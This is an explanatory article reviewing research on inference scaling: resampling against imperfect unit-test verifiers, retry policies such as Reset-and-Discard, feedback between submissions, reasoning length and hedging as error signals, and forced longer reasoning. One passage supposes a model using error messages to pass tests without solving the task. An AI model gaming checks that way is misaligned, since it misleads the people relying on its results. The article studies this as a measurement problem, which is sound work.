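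### False positives in programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which they used as the verifier. To judge whether an accepted program was correct, they used a much larger set of tests that other researchers had written for the same tasks. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

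The weaker the model, the more often programs that passed the original tests were wrong. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off their decimals passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several models, programs that passed the original tests were still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked GPT-4o sample, so no number of retries would let those models match GPT-4o's accuracy.

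Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write more fragile code that passes because of gaps in the tests. The formula predicts the same pattern even if f is equal for all models, because a model with a lower p produces more wrong answers that the tests can miss. Comparing the share of each model's wrong programs that pass would distinguish the two explanations.

The ceiling is also specific to the rule of returning the first answer that passes. A model that collected many passing programs and chose the most common behavior among them could do better when the false positives behave differently from one another.

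In these data, the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, so a high retry count was a warning sign. This surprised Stroebl and colleagues at first, because each sample is drawn independently. They attributed the rise to task difficulty, because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and those that remained after several rejected attempts were mostly hard. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

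They also fitted a model with two kinds of task, much like the mixture above, to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of the tasks are easy with p = 0.87, the rest are hard with p = 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. An accepted program is then right 84% of the time if it came from the first attempt, 58% if it came from the second and 42% if it came from the third.

These percentages determine when to stop. If a correct program gains 1 point and a false positive loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted answer would have a probability above c/(1 + c) of being right. When c is 1, the threshold is 50% and the model should stop after two attempts. When c is 2, the threshold is 67% and the model should make only one attempt. When c is 10, the threshold is 91% and the model shouldn't try at all. These thresholds ignore the cost of computation.

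The measured curves look similar. With c set to 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared. The right value of c depends on the application, and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate it for any real application. Their tests were also written by people, whereas a developer would often have to use tests written by a model, which might miss more errors or reject correct programs.

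### Where the attempts go

If failures reveal that a question is hard, they also show that another attempt at it is likely to be wasted. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer with many questions and a fixed total number of attempts. One policy is to retry each question until it is solved and then move to the next. On the mixture above, with a perfect verifier, an easy question takes two attempts on average and a hard one takes 50, so the hard half of the questions uses 96% of the attempts.

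The alternative, Reset-and-Discard, gives every question one attempt, removes the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. With 100 questions from the same mixture, the first 100 attempts solve 26 questions on average, compared with about five under the first policy.

The method rests on a formula for what failures reveal. After n failed attempts, the weight of each possible value of p is

new weight ∝ original weight × (1 − p)^n.

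If all values of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, were equally common, the average p would be 1/2 before the first attempt and 1/12 after ten failures. A first attempt at a new question would then be much more likely to succeed than an eleventh attempt at the old one. Meir and colleagues prove that it is best to move to a new question after every failure, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

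The gain is largest when many questions have a p close to zero. In many tests, the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The expected number of attempts needed to solve a question is then infinite, and under the first policy the number of solved questions grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power α. Meir and colleagues estimate α = 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, so doubling the attempts would solve only about 27% more questions. With Reset-and-Discard, the number solved grows in proportion to the attempts as long as fresh questions remain.

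Reset-and-Discard was tested by recording up to 100 attempts by each of three open models on each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, then replaying the results in random orders. On average, it had solved more tasks at every budget until both policies had solved everything the model could solve. It doesn't reduce the total number of attempts needed to answer every question, because each question takes the same number of attempts in either order.

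Meir and colleagues report that the 8B model with Reset-and-Discard cost less in dollars than two larger models, but the larger models used the slower policy in that comparison. The whole analysis also assumes a perfect verifier. HumanEval's original tests accept some wrong programs, so the method would discard some unsolved questions as solved.

### Attempts that learn from earlier failures

So far each attempt has started afresh. When a model can see its earlier attempts and the verdicts on them, p and f can both change from one attempt to the next, and a high retry count can be evidence either for or against the final answer being correct.

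When a model never repeats a rejected answer, a late success can be more trustworthy than an early one. Suppose a question has ten equally plausible answers, only one of them right, and the checker always accepts the right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f = 0.05. An answer accepted at the first attempt is right 69% of the time. At the sixth attempt only five candidates remain, and the figure is 83%. At the tenth, only the right answer is left.

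Retries can make an accepted answer less likely to be right if the model uses the error messages to pass the tests without solving the task. If half of all attempts are still correct but the share of wrong attempts that pass rises from 5% to 50%, the chance that an accepted answer is right falls from 95% to 67%.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested retries of this kind on six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the model was told after every submission whether it was correct or, on the medical benchmark, what it scored. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A run counted as a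 success if any of its submissions was right, so the scores measure coverage within a run.

The table shows two gains in percentage points, averaged over the six models. One is the gain from raising the token limit from the top of its usual range to the tested maximum. The other is the gain from the first submission to the best result after further ones:

| Benchmark | Token limit, usual → tested | More tokens | Further submissions, no feedback | Further submissions, feedback |
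|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 hard mathematics problems) | 1 million → 10 million | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert-level questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |

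The gains from more tokens and more submissions can't be added together, because further submissions also use tokens. The token gains varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of about 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11 on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it is based on only twelve problems. The token gains on the two software benchmarks were small mostly because the usual token limit was already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

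On HealthBench, more submissions seem to help while more tokens don't, but the two columns use different scales, since the submission columns count a score above 0.38 as a success. Most of the gain came within three submissions, which can fit into a small budget. Taking the best of several scores also raises the result even if the answers don't improve on average. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. Without a verifier, a user would not know which submission to keep.

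Feedback made a statistically clear difference to final success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On these two benchmarks, successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without. McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback keeps a useful search going. The longer runs could also come from harder questions that models solved only with feedback, so the number of submissions again partly measures difficulty.

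Many models did not use the feedback even to rule out answers already marked wrong. A run ended early if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row had the same meaning. On Humanity's Last Exam, 46% of the runs with feedback ended this way, although the model had been told each time that its answer was wrong. These look like self-consistent errors that persist after being marked wrong, but some models may have stopped looking for a different answer, and the judging model may have missed differences between submissions.

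### One long attempt or ten short ones

A retry count also depends on how much computation each attempt gets. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole token budget with ten independent runs using a tenth each. At the largest budget, using ten runs instead of one raised coverage from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro.

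Splitting a token budget across several runs gives more attempts but can lower each attempt's chance of success. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs started to do better than one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath this took 9 to 10 million tokens, and for three of the four newest models one long run was still better at the budget limit. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

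McFadyen and colleagues also separate the range of tasks a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. They count a task as within reach only if at least two runs solve it. With five runs, a task with p = 0.02 has a 10% chance of at least one success but only a 0.4% chance of at least two, so the rule removes most lucky successes. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, which included a set of cybersecurity tasks. They also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

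Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more computation to solve. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, with a lot of variation around the trend. AISI also gives an illustration of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which implies a steeper rise, so the exact rate is uncertain.

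A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one AISI test, models had to carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens, p would have looked like zero however many times a model tried.

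## The length of reasoning as a warning sign

Reasoning models tend to produce longer traces when they get the answer wrong. Alexandros Dimakis reported this for DeepSeek's R1 in a 2025 post on X, and later studies found the same in other models. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three newer open models and found that the median trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlap a lot, so a long trace is only weak evidence of an error, but measuring it requires no extra samples, access to hidden states or changes to the prompt.

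### Before and after reasoning training

Devic and colleagues tested length as a signal on six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all derived from Qwen2.5. They used ten datasets, mostly of knowledge questions in medicine, science and trivia, and compared length with the model's stated confidence. They asked for this confidence in three ways: as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and alongside the model's five best guesses.

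Reasoning length predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence did. Their AUROCs, averaged over datasets and prompts, were within 0.03 of each other for every model. For OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA.

Before reasoning training, length was much less informative. Althoubi summarises the results as 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models. Devic and colleagues ran a small before-and-after test, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The average AUROC of length rose only from 0.558 to 0.585. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.643, but it fell from 0.667 to 0.637 on Folktexts, a dataset of questions whose answers are inherently uncertain. Stated confidence became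 less informative, with its AUROC falling from 0.618 to 0.559.

GRPO could have created the link between length and errors by itself. It divides each response's advantage by the response's length, so each token of a wrong response receives a smaller penalty when the response is long. A model could then learn to write longer responses when it is wrong. To test this, Devic and colleagues repeated the training with Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division. The average AUROC was 0.591, so the link doesn't depend on the bias in GRPO.

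Stated confidence and length overlap only partly, so combining them helps. Devic and colleagues rescaled both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across each dataset (written z here) and combined them with equal weight:

score = z(stated confidence) − z(length).

For the 32B models, this score was better than either of its parts in 110 of 120 cases (four models, ten datasets and three prompts). It needs no correct answers for tuning.

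All six models come from one family, so the findings might not apply to other models. Length was also less informative on the hardest questions, where the models were often wrong and a user most needs a warning.

### Mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi found a much stronger signal, including in models that weren't reasoning at length. In the same samples he used to measure the collision index, length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics problems, but only between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice ones. On MATH-500 it averaged 0.872 for the four models with reasoning and 0.878 for the four without. The highest value on that benchmark, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi classes as having no reasoning training. He had predicted in writing that length would be more informative with reasoning on, and he reports that the prediction failed.

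Althoubi attributes the difference between the two studies to answer format. The working for a competition problem can take three lines or three pages, and harder problems usually need more of it, so length distinguishes hard problems from easy ones well. A response to a multiple-choice question of fact has a similar length whether or not the model knows the answer. Most of the datasets that Devic and colleagues used consist of such questions, and their AUROCs are close to Althoubi's for multiple choice.

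Format can explain why the mathematics figures are higher, but not why length became more informative after reasoning training, because Devic and colleagues compared models on the same datasets, and so in the same format, before and after training. The two findings are compatible if training makes length informative on knowledge questions, while on competition mathematics length is informative even without it. Althoubi compared four models with reasoning to four without, but two of the latter are Qwen3 with the reasoning mode off, and their weights did go through reasoning training. Only the two Gemma models show that length can be informative on competition mathematics without such training.

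Answer format only roughly predicts how well length separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For OpenThinker2, length had an AUROC of 0.810 on TriviaQA, which asks for free answers, only slightly higher than the 0.795 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. The amount of working the questions require, and how much it varies, is probably a better predictor.

Lucky guesses also explain part of the gap. Under Althoubi's formula for the guessing ceiling, the highest AUROC any score could reach for the Qwen3 models on GPQA was about 0.84 to 0.93, so length could not have matched the 0.965 it reached on AMC.

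Althoubi calls length the least portable of his signals. He fitted his methods on MATH-500 and tested them on the other four benchmarks, where the AUROC of length was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The AUROC of agreement fell for seven of the eight, while the probability of the token sequence became more informative for six. A raw token count has no parameters to fit, so overfitting can't explain the drop for length. Two of the other four benchmarks are multiple choice, and on AMC, which is open-ended, length had a higher AUROC than it had for any model on MATH-500. The difference in format may therefore again explain most of the drop. Either way, a length threshold that a developer chooses on one kind of question needs testing again on another.

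### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues point to forking tokens to explain why long traces are associated with wrong answers. These tokens appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, so the text could easily have gone another way. In reasoning models they include "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". A model that repeatedly reaches such points starts more lines of argument, which makes the trace longer.

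To test this, they calculated the average entropy at each token's position across a dataset and counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens occurred in each trace. For two reasoning models, the median rank correlation between this count and trace length was above 0.8. For OpenThinker2, the count predicted correctness slightly better than length did, with an average AUROC of 0.738 against 0.728. Combining the count with length gave 0.739, so the two measures carry almost the same information.

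The count of a single word can be enough to predict correctness better than chance. For each dataset, Devic and colleagues picked the token whose count best predicted correctness, and the average AUROC was 0.724. The token was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The average is somewhat inflated because they chose the best of 50 candidates on the same data they then scored.

The correlation doesn't show whether forks lengthen a trace or longer traces just contain more forks. The count of almost any common word rises with length, whatever caused the length, so counting 50 ordinary low-entropy words in the same traces would be a useful control. Devic and colleagues show that the AUROC climbs roughly steadily as they add tokens to the count in order of entropy, but adding tokens also makes the count resemble length more closely.

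Althoubi tested hedge counts more directly and concluded that they mostly reflect response length. Counting expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807. When he predicted each response's hedge count from its length and used only the difference between the actual and predicted counts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by length, a cruder correction, gave 0.611, so hedges may carry some information beyond length.

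Braun and colleagues got a similar result with a different word list. The number of distinct words expressing uncertainty in each trace gave AUROCs of 0.559, 0.604 and 0.634 for their three models. Among traces of similar length, these fell to 0.521, 0.544 and 0.586, the last of which is still clearly above chance.

Hedging also appears to be associated with wrong answers on some tasks, independently of length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used a regression that adjusts for length, model and question. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people have also attempted, wrong answers still came with about 0.44 more hedges per thousand characters than right ones (p = 0.0007). On a second set of tasks, the difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The rate of self-correction did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers on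 either set.

### How length leaks into scores and grades

Many confidence scores unintentionally depend on the length of the response. The simplest example is the log-probability of a whole response, which adds up one negative number per token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the total is about −105 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about −211 for one of 2,000. The longer response looks far less certain, even though its tokens were just as probable.

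Dividing by the number of tokens often doesn't fix this. *Uncertainty-LINE* by Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), which both Braun and colleagues and Althoubi cite, found that several supposedly normalised scores still vary with length. Vashurin and colleagues propose estimating the trend of a score against length and subtracting it, but warn that a straight-line trend may be inadequate for multi-step reasoning. That is also a reason for caution about Althoubi's 0.474.

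Graders can depend on length as well. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that length bias in both the score and the grader distorts the measured AUROC. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half short and half long, and 80% of each kind are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness. But if the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of the long right answers, perhaps because extra words make them match the reference less closely, it marks 100 short answers and 180 long ones as wrong. Length then appears to predict the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.60, but only because it predicts the grader's mistakes.

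Althoubi largely avoids this problem by accepting only exact matches with the right number or option letter. But on multiple-choice questions, he counts a response as wrong if it doesn't clearly choose an option. Such responses tend to be longer, especially from the Gemma models, so length looks like a better warning sign on these questions than it is.

Token limits can have the same effect. A response that reaches the limit has the maximum length and usually contains no answer to grade. If researchers mark it wrong, length seems to predict an error that the limit caused. Braun and colleagues exclude these responses, which avoids this problem but may also remove some questions that the model would have failed even without the limit.

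### Comparing traces of similar length

Braun and colleagues measured how much of various scores' performance comes from response length. They tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, open reasoning models with about 24 to 31 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, TriviaQA and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by token count into ten equal groups, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. A score that only tracks length should average near 0.5.

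Some of the average AUROCs were:

| Score | All traces | Traces of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR adds random noise to the model's weights, measures how much the token probabilities change over five passes, and sums the result over the response. It loses about half of its advantage over chance when the traces have similar lengths. Over all traces, semantic entropy does no better than counting tokens, even though it uses ten samples. But it loses very little of its advantage when the traces have similar lengths, so it must contain information that length doesn't.

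Braun and colleagues propose a score called U-Lens. They start from words that express doubt or certainty, find the corresponding directions in the model's hidden states, and measure how far the state at the end of the reasoning points towards doubt. They then multiply this by the average token entropy. The score uses one response and requires no training on right and wrong answers. It had the highest AUROC for every model in the length-matched comparison. Over all traces, however, it beat length for only two of the three models. For Magistral, its AUROC was 0.657, compared with 0.678 for length.

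A score that does worse under length matching may still help someone decide which answers to check, because length itself predicts errors. But TokUR's five extra passes are hard to justify when counting tokens does almost as well. Matching by length also doesn't hold the question fixed, so the AUROCs that remain after matching may still come largely from separating easy questions from hard ones.

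To go beyond comparing existing traces, Braun and colleagues lengthened the reasoning themselves. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, with an empty reasoning block. They then filled the block with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and kept the answer the same. At each length they checked that the model would still give this answer at temperature zero. The numbers were irrelevant to the answer, so a good score should have stayed roughly the same.

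Summed scores, including TokUR, rose steadily, as if the model were becoming less certain. Average token entropy and other averages moved towards the value for the counting text, which is very predictable. The hidden-state part of U-Lens changed modestly and then levelled off. Ordinary reasoning is far less predictable than counting, so the size of these shifts won't carry over to real traces, but the test does show that irrelevant text can change both summed and averaged scores. Braun and colleagues left out semantic entropy because it requires new answers, and the test depended on keeping the answer fixed.

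### Doubts that the model checks

Counting hedges treats a doubt that the model goes on to check in the same way as one that it leaves open. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to tell them apart. They count a trace's hedges h, such as "not sure", and its checking phrases v, such as "let me verify", and calculate

ratio = h / (v + 1).

A trace with six hedges has a ratio of 2 if it contains two checks and a ratio of 1 if it contains five. A higher ratio should mean a less reliable answer. Both counts tend to grow as the trace gets longer, so the ratio removes much of the effect of length. If a trace with four hedges and three checks doubled in length at the same rates, its ratio would rise only from 1 to 1.14.

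The wording of doubt varies between models, so Pandey and colleagues built a separate phrase list for each one from 90 traces, without using the correct answers. Their full score, SelfDoubt, puts the ratio and the model's stated confidence on the same scale and adds them. They tested it on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, for 21 runs in all. Four of the models were open, and their full traces were available. For the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning.

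| Score | Full traces | Summaries | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Length plus stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.757 | 0.720 | 0.741 |
| Length | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |

The ratio clearly beat length on full traces, by 0.09, but the two were practically equal on summaries. A harder test compares SelfDoubt with the combination of length and stated confidence that Devic and colleagues proposed. SelfDoubt did better in 12 of the 21 runs, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.15), though its advantage on full traces alone was significant (p = 0.026). For a developer who sees only summaries, the phrase lists seem to add little to a token count.

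Traces without a single hedge made up 25% of the total, and their answers were right 96.1% of the time. Pandey and colleagues read the 54 answers marked wrong and blamed all but eight on wrong answer keys, grading problems or ambiguous questions, which would raise accuracy to 99.4%. But they reread only those answers, so they couldn't find any that the grader had wrongly marked as right.

How often this rule applies also depends on the model. It covered 53% of Claude's answers but only 4% of Qwen3 4B's, and Gemini produced only seven traces without a hedge. A trace with no hedges is also likely to be short, so accepting the shortest quarter of each model's traces might work nearly as well. Comparing the two rules would show how much the wording matters.

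### The shape of a trace

Some researchers track the model's uncertainty from token to token instead of counting words. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarised each reasoning trace with 30 numbers, including the average uncertainty early, midway and late in the trace, and how steeply it falls. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles.

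The best AUROC of these uncertainty profiles was 0.807, for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. The same model's profiles reached only 0.519 on ProntoQA. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less over the course of the trace. A classifier that used only the first 300 tokens still reached 0.801 on GSM8K, though 300 tokens may be most of the trace for a school math problem.

Grünefeld and colleagues mainly compare the profile with other confidence scores, not with length, so the 0.807 doesn't show that it works better than counting tokens. Length could also affect the profile indirectly. If uncertainty falls by the same amount over twice as many tokens, the slope per token is half as steep.

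Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network on the sequence of token confidences, without showing it the question or the text. They drew 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Comparing windows of 64 tokens, they found that the confidences near the end of a trace were generally the most informative about correctness. The windows were all the same size, so this pattern doesn't simply come from seeing more tokens.

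Liu and colleagues also used their network's scores as weights in a vote and report higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, whereas Althoubi found no significant gain from any of his seven weighting methods. The higher accuracy means the scores must reflect more than the question's difficulty, because weights change a vote only by favoring some samples over others for the same question. A pooled AUROC can't show this. Liu and colleagues had the advantage of training their network on hundreds of questions with known answers, with 16 times as many samples per question as Althoubi.

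*TRACES* (2026) labels each step of a trace by type and looks for loops, where the reasoning returns to the same kinds of step. On MATH-500 problems, the open model QwQ-32B averaged 15.9 loops in its wrong traces and 4.8 in its right ones. A longer trace has more room for loops, so loops per thousand tokens would be a fairer measure.

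## What happens when a model is made to think longer

Long reasoning traces often end in wrong answers, but this may only be because hard questions lead to both long traces and errors. Experimenters can test whether the extra reasoning itself causes errors by having a model answer the same questions with both short and long traces.

### Ways to set the length

Experimenters use four main methods:

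- An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, tells the model roughly how much to reason.
- A token limit caps the reasoning, either through a number in the prompt or through software that cuts the trace off.
- Forced continuation keeps the model going past its own stopping point. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the software removes it and inserts a word such as "Wait". *s1* (2025) introduced this method.
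- Early stopping ends the trace before the model would and asks for an answer. Inserting an empty reasoning block removes the reasoning altogether.

A model doesn't always use the budget it gets. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest correlation between the number of tokens requested and the number the models wrote. Forced continuation controls the length much more tightly, but the word inserted after the model has finished also suggests that something was wrong with its answer. A loss of accuracy may come from that suggestion rather than from the extra thinking.

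Gema and colleagues also let the model choose how long to reason. They drew five samples per question without mentioning a budget, ranked them by length, and calculated accuracy at each rank. Each question contributes one sample to every rank, so question difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks. But the longest sample may be long because the model ran into a contradiction and started over, in which case shortening it might not help.

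### Gains on mathematics and code

Extra reasoning helps on mathematics, and the first few hundred tokens can make a large difference. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 134 mathematics questions to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. It answered 27% correctly with no reasoning and 56% with about 200 tokens. The model in *s1* reached 57% on AIME 2024 with 7,320 thinking tokens, though its gains eventually levelled off. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the effort from low to high on OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet added an average of 10.8 percentage points on GPQA.

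In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, newer models improved clearly on FrontierMath with much larger budgets, but hardly at all on the software benchmarks, where the usual limits were already high. A run could include several submissions, so the gains don't come only from longer traces.

However, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with reasoning length and then falls.

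### Past the model's own stopping point

Accuracy rises and then falls most clearly when a model is forced to keep thinking. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly inserted "Wait" into the traces of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest model was right 82.2% of the time with its usual traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

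A test this easy leaves little room for improvement. At 82.2% accuracy, there are 4.6 right answers for every wrong one, so another "Wait" raises accuracy only if its chance of correcting a wrong answer is more than 4.6 times its chance of spoiling a right one. At 87.3% accuracy, it must be more than 6.9 times. Once the model has fixed the mistakes it can find, even a small chance of abandoning a right answer lowers accuracy.

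Ghosal and colleagues have a different explanation. They think the early gain is an illusion caused by more varied answers. In their mathematical illustration, a model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward is another bell curve with standard deviation τ, and its peak is a distance d from the model's average answer. The expected reward is

exp(−d² / 2s²) / √(2πs²), where s² = σ² + τ².

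The reward is largest when s = d. If d = 3 and τ = 1, it rises until σ reaches √8, or about 2.8, and then falls, because more variation at first brings more answers near the peak but later spreads them too thinly. If d is smaller than τ, any extra variation lowers the reward.

The illustration fits mathematics problems poorly, because a nearly correct answer still counts as wrong. For accuracy to rise from 82.2% to 87.3%, a net 29% of the wrong answers must become exactly right. Random variation in the answers would rarely do that. Some of the early gain probably comes from the model correcting real errors or finishing work it had ended too soon.

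To test their explanation, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers from the same trace after each "Wait" and measured the answers' entropy. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0 at about 16,100 tokens, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%.

Those values seem too high to come from differences between answers alone. If 78.3% of the answers were right and the rest were spread evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers, the entropy would be at most about 2.0 nats. The measure probably also counts different wordings of the same answer, as naive entropy does. The output became more varied, but it isn't clear how much more varied the answers became.

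This result is compatible with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. He compared complete samples with reasoning on and off, and let the model decide when to end each trace, up to a limit of 32,768 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues made the model continue past the point where it would have stopped, and resampled only the final answer.

One recommended alternative to forcing a longer trace is to spend the tokens on separate traces and take a majority vote. With about 16,000 tokens, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1 points to about 92%, some 22 points above a single forced trace of the same total length. But the best forced trace reached 87.3%, about five points lower, with far fewer tokens. The advantage of voting also depends on the task. In the AI Security Institute's tests on FrontierMath, one long run did better than ten short ones at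 all but the largest token budgets.

### Right answers that the model abandons

Stopping a model's reasoning early can show whether it had the right answer before it finished. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after every step and added a fixed ending that made the model answer. They call it harmful overthinking when at least one of these early answers is right but the final answer is wrong.

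Most of the tests used models that answer questions about images. On a benchmark of visual mathematics, the model VL-Rethinker was right 70.5% of the time with no reasoning and 73.0% after its full trace. Stopping each trace at the first right answer would have given 84.9%. The 11.9-point difference between full traces and traces stopped this way is the rate of harmful overthinking.

Stopping at the first right answer requires already knowing the right answer. The 84.9% is a form of coverage, since it counts a question as solved if any of the cuts gives the right answer. A model that switches between two candidates will often land on the right one by luck, and VL-Rethinker had many chances to do so because its traces averaged 26 steps on this benchmark.

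Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain harmful overthinking, because it was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This is reasonable evidence, but the rate can't exceed the share of wrong final answers, so it will tend to be higher on harder questions in any format. The early-stopping rules they tested shortened the traces but did not reduce harmful overthinking. They also report the problem in text-only tests of Qwen3 and InternS1.

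*When More Thinking Hurts* describes a similar pattern on AIME, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. The study describes a single deterministic run on 60 problems, which can't produce either percentage. It also reports that after 12,000 tokens, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That net loss of 55 would lower accuracy on 60 problems by about 92 points, not 0.9. These results deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

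Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the fall to errors accumulating with each step, at a rate that depends on the difficulty of the subtask. The paper itself attributes it to the limited capacity of the model's attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier text. Both causes could operate in the same trace.

### Tasks where longer reasoning misleads

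Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, stayed high as models reasoned for longer. Ghosal and colleagues saw a large drop on GSM8K, but they used smaller models and forced them to continue reasoning. So longer reasoning alone doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on easy mathematics.

Gema and colleagues then built tasks that they expected to cause trouble. The results below come from requested budgets, except for the logic puzzles, where the losses were clearest at lengths the model chose:

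| Task | Effect of longer reasoning | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count two objects in a text with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | It considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers |
| Count two objects in a text with irrelevant Python code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved | It tried to use the code |
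| Answer a trivial question worded like a famous paradox | Claude Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate | They applied the complicated solution to the real paradox |
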